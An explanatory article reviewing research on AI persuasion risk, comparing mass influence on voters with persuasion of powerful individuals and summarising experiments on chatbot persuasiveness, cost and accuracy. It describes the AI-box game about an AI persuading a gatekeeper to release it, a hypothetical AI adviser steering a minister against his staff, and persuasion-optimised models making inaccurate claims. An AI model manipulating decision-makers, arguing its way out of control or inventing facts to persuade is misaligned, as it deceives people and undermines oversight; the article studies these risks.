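# AI persuasion risk: mass exposure and superhuman persuasion of key individuals

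## Two ways AI persuasion could cause large-scale harm

AI persuasion happens when an AI system changes what people believe, want or do, even if nobody intends the change. The system may be a chatbot that answers questions about an election, a companion app that a lonely user talks to every evening, or a feed that picks the next video. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) leave intent out of their definition. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of that.

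People fear that AI persuasion could cause large-scale harm by two routes. In the mass-exposure route, very many ordinary AI conversations each shift people slightly, and the harm comes from their combined influence. In the key-individual route, AI persuades a few people with unusual power, such as a head of government, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. Mass-exposure harm grows with use, but key-individual harm could occur even if hardly anyone used AI, provided the AI was persuasive enough.

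### Many small shifts

Burtell and Woodside imagine someone who watches a political debate and then messages their virtual romantic partner. The chatbot asks what they thought of it, then uses language tailored to that user to cast doubt on one candidate's competence. A single chat like this matters little. But if ten million voters used the same app, its owner favoured one side, and the chats won over one voter in a hundred, the favoured candidate would gain 100,000 votes, enough to decide many close elections.

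The harm scales with use because each conversation adds a small amount, so halving the number of people who talk to the system would roughly halve its total influence. The system does not have to be more persuasive than a human canvasser, because it costs less and can keep talking to voters when a campaign would have run out of volunteers. Chatbots have already reached large audiences. According to Burtell and Woodside, the companion chatbot Xiaoice, which Microsoft created for the Asian market, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. That figure does not show how many of them heard a political message from it.

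Human persuaders push in many directions and partly cancel each other out, whereas one widely used system can push all its users the same way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described how this could happen unintentionally in the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). In his example, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and "subtly convinces you of something". His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because, in his experience as a professor, people are hard to persuade.

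### A few decisive people

In another scenario, a defence minister starts using an AI adviser for briefings. The advice is good, and after some months the minister consults the system before any human colleague. In a crisis, the system persuades the minister to give an order that the general staff opposes. Most citizens have never heard of the system.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment around the simplest version of this situation, in which one AI tries to persuade one person. One player acts as an AI confined to a computer, and the other is the Gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. The game is a response to people who cannot imagine that even a far superhuman AI could change their minds once they had decided. The rules allow only one Gatekeeper, who may not talk to friends during the game or make the AI argue before a committee,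 so the Gatekeeper lacks most of the support a real decision-maker would have.

This route depends on how persuasive the system is, because few people are in a position to start a war or release a dangerous AI system. Let *p* be the chance that the system gets one such person to take a particular harmful step, and let *k* be the number of such people it can try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With ten targets, that chance is about 10% if *p* is 1%, and 99.9% if *p* is 50%. On the mass-exposure route, a weak persuader can compensate by talking to millions more people, but here *k* stays small, so only a higher *p* makes much difference.

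There is no sharp threshold at which *p* becomes dangerous, and even a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe is worrying. *p* depends on more than the system's eloquence. It is higher when the system has built up trust over months or the target is isolated or vain, and lower when the target has staff, rivals and a habit of suspicion. The two routes can also overlap, because ministers may use the same chatbot as everyone else, and wide adoption would then give the system access to powerful people too.

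### Reasons, manipulation and false identity

An AI system can change someone's mind through rational persuasion or manipulation. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, as when a chatbot sets out the costs of a railway line and the reader comes to oppose it. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement, for instance by playing on loneliness or fear. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes manipulated people as feeling "played" and unable, on reflection, to understand their own motives.

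Some scholars use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. The review also includes manipulation, partly because a person or an AI system instructed to change someone's opinion is likely to mix reasons with manipulation, and an experimenter who records only how far the opinion moved cannot separate the two afterwards. Coercion and exploitation fall outside this broader definition and belong to the wider category of influence.

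Deepfake impersonation is a separate problem from persuasion by argument. A fraudster uses AI-generated voice, image or video to pose as a particular real person, and may not need an argument. An accountant who hears the chief executive's voice order a transfer pays because the order seems legitimate. Calling the executive back on a known number would stop that fraud, but it would do nothing against a chatbot that says it is one and argues well. Labelling AI messages may not help much either. Burtell and Woodside point out that people can be persuaded by a speaker they know to be a machine, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found messages were no less persuasive when labelled as AI. So if a fake voice fools a powerful person, that is evidence of poor identity checks, but only weak evidence that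 AI could persuade the same person without hiding what it is.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the numbers in the debate come from randomised experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from British and American universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran four of them. Their first shows the usual design. Each persuadee (the person whom a persuader tries to convince) went through these steps:

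1. The persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Software assigned the persuadee at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation, which was a chat with a ChatGPT model about a neutral, non-political topic.
3. The two sides talked by text. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns, a turn being one message from the persuadee and the reply to it.
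4. The persuadee rated the same stance again.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that might affect the result, including their politics and stubbornness. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversations caused the difference. The control conversation is needed because people often give a slightly different answer when they hear a question twice. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and those who talked to the AI end at 58 while the control group ends at 53. The persuasive effect is 5 percentage points, the gap between the final averages, not the 8 points by which the first group moved.

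An average shift of 5 points among 1,000 people could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that 100 people moved by 50 points and the other 900 didn't move. These cases have quite different political consequences, because someone whose support rises from 20 to 25 is still an opponent. Yes-or-no choices are easier to interpret, since an effect of 5 percentage points means that five more people in every hundred say yes. In a town with 40,000 voters, that would be 2,000 people if every voter had the conversation.

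That last condition concerns exposure, meaning whether, how often and for how long people encounter a persuasive message. In an experiment, the researchers arrange the exposure and pay for it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that people who would never sign up for one may respond differently.

An experiment of this kind measures the average effect on a participant, which is one of the quantities needed to estimate harm from mass exposure. It is much less useful for predicting whether AI could persuade a key individual. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and moving a slider had no consequences for them. A minister deciding whether to sign an order has advisers to consult and a career to lose, and an average over thousands of other people does not show whether that minister would give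 way.

### Three meanings of "superhuman persuasion"

Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than humans can, but writers differ on which humans to compare AI with. The lowest standard is the average person, which in experiments usually means a survey worker paid a modest hourly wage to argue a case. A higher standard is the average expert, such as a champion debater or professional fundraiser. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems already surpass this standard in text conversations. Burtell and Woodside consider what would happen if AI were more persuasive than 99% of humans, a standard a system could meet while still being less persuasive than the top 1%.

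The phrase can also mean the ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything. OpenAI included a similar threshold in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes this "Critical" threshold, which a model would reach if its content could convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". He likens the "High" level below it to the skill of a "country-wide change agent".

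OpenAI later moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Those measures mostly suit the mass-exposure route. thezvi objected that society at large could not cope with a persuader at the Critical level, even with advance warning.

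An AI can be the best persuader and still be far from irresistible. Among persuadees who at first opposed the stance they were given, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Despite the AI's large lead, more than half of the opponents who talked to it still did not support the stance, on policy questions where agreeing required no sacrifice.

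Through mass exposure, even an AI system that is a mediocre persuader can do damage if its audience is huge. A system that could convince almost anyone could clearly cause large-scale harm by persuading key individuals. It is much less clear whether a system somewhat better than human experts could do the same. That depends largely on how often skilled humans have talked powerful people into ruinous decisions.

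### Where the worry came from

Yudkowsky's game dates from the early 2000s, when no program could hold a serious conversation, and it involved a single listener. By 2020 language models had improved enough for Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, to consider persuasion tools in general. His examples ranged from software that analyses audiences to a "coach" that tells a human user how to win over a particular target. Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, and he thought public reasoning would suffer some damage but not collapse. Still, he gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

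Three years later, Burtell and Woodside examined the mechanics of AI persuasion in more detail. They argued that an AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, continue a tedious conversation without tiring, and check in with a patient far more often than a doctor could. They also argued that AI systems are at a disadvantage because they lack a body and first-hand experience, and because people distrust new technologies. They doubted whether people feel the same pressure to conform in a private chat with a machine as they do among other people.

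In a post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", with possibly "very strange outcomes". He did not specify which humans he had in mind. If he meant that AI could convince almost anyone, his prediction implies that it could cause harm by persuading key individuals while it was still worse than people at much else.

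Floridi (2024), a philosopher, coined the term "hypersuasion" in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for the pervasive power of AI to limit and shape people's capacity for free and independent decisions. He has in mind systems that choose which news a person sees, or which film, school or job to suggest, and that can sway voters by presenting some information and withholding the rest. Such systems can influence people without winning an argument because they are present in so many choices, so hypersuasion belongs to the mass-exposure route.

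*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions will have time to adapt because AI's risks arise mainly from deployment. This argument applies well to mass-exposure harm, which grows with use and could become visible while still small. Key-individual harm would not depend on widespread adoption, so the paper's reassurance about that route depends on a separate prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

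## Models of mass influence: reach multiplied by effect

The gross effect of mass exposure can be modeled as the number of people who have a relevant conversation with an AI system, multiplied by the persuasive effect of one conversation and by retention, the share of that effect that remains at a later date. The net effect is this figure minus any influence pushing the same people the other way and any persuasion that would have happened without the system.

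Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that 10% of them discuss an issue on which it takes a side:

- 100 million × 10% = 10 million people with a relevant conversation
- 10 million × 2 pp = 200,000 people who come round to the chatbot's side
- 200,000 × 15% = 30,000 people who are still on that side months later

The 15% is close to the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured five to ten months after their experiments. The 2 pp is well below what chatbots achieve when researchers instruct them to persuade, because a chatbot answering a casual question is not trying to persuade anyone.

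The figure of 30,000 is only an illustration, because errors in the inputs multiply together. If the last three inputs are each too high by a factor of three, the true figure is about 1,100, and if they are each too low by the same factor, it is 810,000.

The example also assumes that every conversation pushes the same way. If half of them push each way, 15,000 people move in each direction and the net change is zero. With a 60–40 split, the net change is 6,000. If a coin toss decided the direction of each conversation, the net change would usually be below 350. Some harm can still occur when the net change is zero, for instance if a flattering chatbot strengthens everyone's existing opinion, but it would not change who wins a vote.

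### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message, by coming across it and paying attention, before accepting or rejecting it. The share of people a campaign persuades is the share who receive its message multiplied by the share of those who change their minds because of it. If a chatbot has an effect of 5 percentage points on the people who talk to it, but only one person in a hundred agrees to do so, the average effect across everyone the campaign approached is 0.05 percentage points.

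Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the effect of a conversation, not whether people would choose to have one, because the researchers pay participants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, describes getting people to engage as a critical bottleneck. The long, information-heavy conversations that moved opinions the most are the ones that people with little interest in politics are least likely to sit through unpaid. The same bottleneck may apply to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the choice of rhetorical strategy seemed to matter less for behaviour than for attitudes, which suggests that the main difficulty is getting people to engage at all.

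Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Because total influence is reach multiplied by effect, differences in reach usually change the total more. A post that reaches 10,000 people and persuades 1% of them persuades 100 people. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise the total to 200, while showing the original post to a million people would raise it to 10,000.

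Other researchers also find that persuasiveness varies little. According to the political scientist Coppock, people who see a message move towards it by small, similar amounts. Munger, who studies media effects, writes that experiments rarely find that one type of media is more than twice as powerful as another. AI widens this range a little. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinions nearly three times as far as ordinary survey workers did, but only about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did.

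Tappin's argument is based on how much the persuasiveness of messages has varied so far, and a new kind of persuader could fall outside that range. A system that could convince almost anyone of almost anything would have an effect approaching 100 pp, about fifty times the 2 pp in the example. That difference would matter as much as a fiftyfold difference in audience. A system that only outperforms human experts would have a far smaller effect.

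The arithmetic above also leaves out repeated use, because it counts one conversation per person. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might shift a little further each week, or might shift once and then stop, and the total would be very different in the two cases. Munger complains that media experiments still last only about 15 minutes, whereas people spend years with the media they choose.

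### The price of persuading one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of both of Zaller's steps. In the first experiment, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the cheaper in-state tuition rate at state colleges. Others discussed the same proposal with a chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both treatments raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was still about 5 points five weeks later, so the researchers used 5 points for both in their cost calculation.

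For advertising, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect a non-skippable YouTube advert would keep in real life, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, because field studies of campaigning often find minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. This gave an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, a price practitioners quoted for the 2024 election, persuading one person would cost $100.

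To price the chatbot, they tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to it:

- Adverts on Meta's platforms brought in 55 conversations for $199.74. With about 5 cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68.
- Meta adverts that offered people $1 to chat brought the cost down to $2.64.
- Recruiting on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $2.39.

The estimate assumes that these conversations had the full effect of 5 percentage points, or one person persuaded for every 20 conversations. On that assumption, the chatbot cost $74, $53 or $48 per person persuaded, which looks cheaper than advertising.

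Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot was harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert that offered money, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the same advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. At the trial's prices, that campaign would cost roughly $4 million. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet have substantially greater potential for mass persuasion than existing methods. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the 2026 journal version puts the chatbot's cost at $48 to $75 and reaches the same conclusion.

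The chatbot looks cheaper only because the calculation discounts the two methods so differently. The advert keeps 1% of its survey effect, and the chatbot keeps all of it. This table applies the same discount to both:

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Advertising, cost per persuaded person | Chatbot, cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
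| 60% | $1.70 | $80–123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

Chen and colleagues compared the advertising figure in the top row with the chatbot figure in the bottom row. Within any single row, advertising is about 50 to 70 times cheaper, because the two methods had the same effect in the survey but a view costs 5 cents and a conversation costs at least $2.39. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, it loses its cost advantage if adverts keep more than about 2% of theirs.

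There is reason to discount advertising more heavily, since viewers can ignore an advert, whereas someone who types replies to a chatbot is paying at least some attention. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital adverts in a real election and found only a small effect on vote share. But 100% is too high for the chatbot. Chen and colleagues counted a conversation on Meta if the user wrote a single message, while participants in the experiment typically wrote four. They acknowledge that their survey participants engaged more willingly than the people they recruited on Meta. They also warn that the 57,000 may be an upper bound, because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers.

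Counting these people as "votes" likely overstates the effect of both methods. The 5 pp is a change in support for one tuition policy, and someone can change their mind about tuition fees without changing which party they vote for.

Better chatbots narrow the gap only slightly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four newer systems in August 2025 against campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by about 20 pp on average and the advert by 13.5 pp. On the minimum wage, the chatbots averaged 13.6 pp, compared with about 6 pp for an advert in an earlier study. These are immediate effects. If the advantage lasted, the chatbot would be about 1.5 to 2.3 times better value than in the table, far too little to offset a fifty-fold difference in the price of exposure.

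A company that already has the audience pays for computing but not for recruitment, because its users open the chatbot for their own reasons. It would spend about $1 per persuaded person at 5 cents a conversation and with the full 5-percentage-point effect, or about $7 with the 14% discount, the same as an advertiser. Reach would also be less of a problem, since the leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. The analysis by Chen and colleagues is therefore much more reassuring about an outside campaign that has to lure voters into a chat than about the owner of a popular chatbot.

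### When a small shift changes the outcome

Thirty thousand people would make no difference in most national elections, but they could decide a close one. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes. If the 30,000 people in the example were spread across the United States in proportion to population, about 2,000 of them would live in Florida, and enough of those might vote to change the result. Nobody could have known beforehand that Florida would be so close, so anyone relying on such an effect would be gambling unless they could influence voters everywhere at once.

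A widely used chatbot that leans towards one party can shift opinion slightly towards that party in many places at once. The party might then win most of the close races instead of half.

Small shifts matter less where there is no threshold to cross. If support for a government's energy policy rose from 52% to 52.03%, the government would not notice and polls could not detect the change. Mass exposure would need a much larger effect, or many years for small effects to accumulate, to change what a country believes about immigration or war.

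### What the conversation replaces

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. People who stopped talking to chatbots about politics might search the web, watch a campaign advert or ask a relative instead, and each of these could also change their minds. Recent chatbots have a large effect compared with no persuasion at all, and a smaller one compared with reading a persuasive text. The evidence is mixed on whether they are more persuasive than video adverts.

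In the immigration results above, the chatbot adds 20 pp if the campaign would never otherwise have reached the person, but only about 7 pp if the person would have watched the advert. The campaign could even lose support by switching from adverts to chatbots. If it can get 100 people to watch a 30-second advert, but only 20 of them to chat about politics for ten minutes, then at the rates in the survey the advert wins over 13 or 14 people and the chatbot four.

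Displacement also affects whether a change counts as harm. Political adverts are full of spin and selective facts, so a chatbot that replaces one could change people's votes and still leave them better informed if it misleads them less, or worse informed if it misleads them more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between AI systems, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less. The people being persuaded mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

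The European Union's AI Act depends on the same comparison. It prohibits manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means, which could be no AI at all or a different version of the same AI. Researchers do not have a good answer either, because they know little about what chatbot conversations replace. The answer may also change as more people use chatbots, because the friends they would once have called may be talking to chatbots too.

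### Who controls the distribution

If exposure varies more than persuasiveness, then influence over public opinion depends more on controlling which system people use than on having the most eloquent one. Hackenburg and colleagues take this possibility seriously, although their own experiments show how persuasive AI has become. They suggest that power could go to rich companies, campaigns and states that can deploy the best systems. It could also go to the companies that supply those systems. Giving both sides in an election equal access to the same company's system does not make the contest fair, because the company can decide which positions the system will argue for.

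They also describe effects in the opposite direction. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a richer rival, and platforms can use identity checks to keep AI persuaders away from their users. But the charity would still have to find an audience, which accounts for nearly all the cost in Chen and colleagues' figures.

Producing text was only one of the constraints on propaganda. Text must also be read to persuade anyone, and readers' attention does not grow with the supply of text. Some writers nevertheless expect AI to overcome the exposure problem through volume. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, argues that political actors can shape attitudes by generating large amounts of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without psychological profiling. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to go on consuming little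 political news even when AI is widespread, and expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, note that the dramatic effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

The evidence supports these sceptics on campaigns that have to compete for attention. The 2024 elections are weaker evidence about chatbots that people choose to consult, because far fewer people used them then and the systems were less persuasive. A voter who asks a chatbot which party has the better housing policy has completed Zaller's first step without any campaign paying for it.

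A company could bias even a mediocre AI system's answers on a topic by changing its instructions, and everyone who asked about that topic would get the biased answer. A handful of executives might control that decision, so anyone who persuaded them would gain the reach of the whole system.

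## Controlled experiments on changing opinions

When researchers instruct an AI system to argue for a policy, one conversation typically moves people's opinions by about 10 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, measured immediately afterwards. No group of humans has yet moved opinions as far in the same setting. The shift was much smaller when Americans were choosing between presidential candidates. It also varies with how developers train the system and what users tell it to do.

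### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person it was talking to, and measured how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

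| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the persuadee | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The extra training used a second model, called a reward model. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method raised the persuasive effect of an open model (one that anyone can download and modify) from about 6 pp to 9 pp, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. A propagandist could therefore build a good persuader without depending on a company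 that might refuse to help. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

In an earlier experiment with written messages, Hackenburg and others had found that larger models were only slightly more persuasive. According to Bocconi University, 24 models wrote messages of about 200 words on American policy issues, and nearly 26,000 Americans took part. The average AI message moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points, about as much as a message written by a human. Larger models did better mainly because they were more likely to write something coherent and on topic, which the best models already did nearly every time. In the *Science* experiments, GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points in a conversation, compared with 6.1 points with a written message.

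At 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase, developers would need almost a million times more computing power to raise the effect from 10.6 to 20 pp through size alone. Changes in training can increase persuasiveness faster. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, yet the later one was 3.5 pp more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Anyone who forecasts persuasiveness from model size could therefore miss a sudden rise.

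The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 pp, and those told to present facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 pp. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that campaigners use, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader listens without judgement and swaps personal stories.

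Finally, the researchers estimated the effect of combining the best model, training and instructions. The average effect would be 15.9 percentage points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those are large shifts for one short chat, but a typical opponent who started at 20 would end at about 46, still short of agreement.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

Fitting arguments to each listener, which many people worry will make AI persuasive, added only 0.4 pp on average in the *Science* experiments, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 pp. The models received each participant's rating of the issue and the reasons they gave, and some also used nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more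 persuasive than a generic one.

An experiment by Salvi and colleagues seems to point the other way. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the experiment involved 900 people and that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information. It also reports an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion compared with a human who had no such information. These are probably the same result in two forms, since raising even odds by 81.2% gives a probability of 64.4%. The comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it cannot show how much the information contributed.

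Other studies also disagree about whether personalised messages are more persuasive than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personality or values did better, but also large studies that found little benefit. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results conflict because researchers personalise in different ways, and that matching messages to personality and moral values may be more useful than matching them to age or party.

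For mass persuasion, the larger experiments suggest that a campaign would gain more from a better general argument than from personal data on each voter. They are much less informative about persuading a key individual, because they personalised arguments using a few survey answers, which reveal far less than long acquaintance would. An assistant that had handled a minister's email for a year could use information about which colleagues the minister distrusts and which arguments worked last time. None of these experiments tested personalisation of that kind.

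### AI against skilled humans

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders every reasonable advantage. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 survey workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The experiments also included professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

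| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads come from a model that pools three studies, while the last compares coached debaters with the AI in their own study. By the same within-study comparison, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 percentage points before coaching.

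For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

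Individual humans differed surprisingly little. Among 318 estimates for individual persuaders, the highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, while the AI average was 13.9 pp. The statistical method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, because someone with only a couple of dozen conversations can score very high by luck. Even without that adjustment, only three persuaders scored significantly above the AI. If all of them had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have done so by luck.

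These results show that AI can beat the average expert, and probably everyone in this sample, at persuading strangers by text, but not that it can beat the most persuasive humans who ever lived. A short text chat may leave little room for exceptional skill, so a politician who can win over a cabinet in six months of meetings might do no better in one than a good debater. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople might have done better than the groups they hired.

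The AI's lead was largest among people who disagreed at the start. It won over 48% of them, although some of these may have started close to the middle of the scale. The lead was 5.4 pp among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 pp among those who knew less. That difference is modest, but powerful people usually know more than survey participants about the decisions they make.

### Speed, length and claim density

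The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To measure how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, although its conversations lasted as many turns as before.

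The researchers think the long, fast messages work because they contain more claims. They tested this explanation through claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation:

1. Software picked out every statement that someone could check, and counted the statements in each conversation. "Rents here rose by 8% last year" would count, while "that seems unfair" would not.
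2. The researchers averaged the counts for each type of persuader. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version about 12.
3. They compared these averages with the persuasive effects of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Claim density accounted for 89% of the differences between the groups (R² = 0.89).
4. They checked whether AI was still more persuasive than humans once they had adjusted for the number of claims. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

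Ratings from the people being persuaded fit this account. When the AI had to slow down and write less, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their sense that it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and they found it more human.

The R² of 0.89 is less conclusive than it sounds because it describes 13 averages, which smooth out nearly all the differences between people. It can't be used to predict how one person would react. The restricted AI's responses also differed from the normal one's in length, speed and claims, and any of these differences could have made it less persuasive.

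The debaters' results are harder to explain by the number of claims alone. The reported increase implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five after coaching, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made about 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or done something else well.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues ran experiments on American policy issues using the instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study, which told chatbots to present facts. They found no overall gain in persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose slightly, from 17.4 to 20.3 pp, while GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. Larger shifts in opinion were correlated with suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a state representative, but not with named sources and numbers. This may be partly because the chatbots tended to suggest action to people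 who already seemed convinced. But GPT-5's drop was measured between randomly assigned groups, so instructions to use more facts do not reliably make every model more persuasive.

If claim density does explain most of the AI's lead, the logarithmic relationship suggests a limit, because each tripling of the number of claims adds roughly the same amount. Going from 12 to 37 claims went with a gain of about 4 percentage points, so gaining another 4 would take more than 100 claims in one conversation, which few people would read. A system that could convince almost anyone of almost anything would probably need some other method.

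### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

An AI fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, rated 81% of the AI's claims in the *Science* experiments as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination designed for maximum persuasion, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

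Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and invents the rest. On this view, false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Hackenburg's group tested this by telling one model to make up information, and the model became no more persuasive. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

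False claims do not seem to make a persuader much less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Unlike most voters, a head of government has staff who can check a figure, but only if someone shows it to them.

### Choosing between candidates

Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues ran a related set of experiments on elections, which *Nature* published in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them,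 according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

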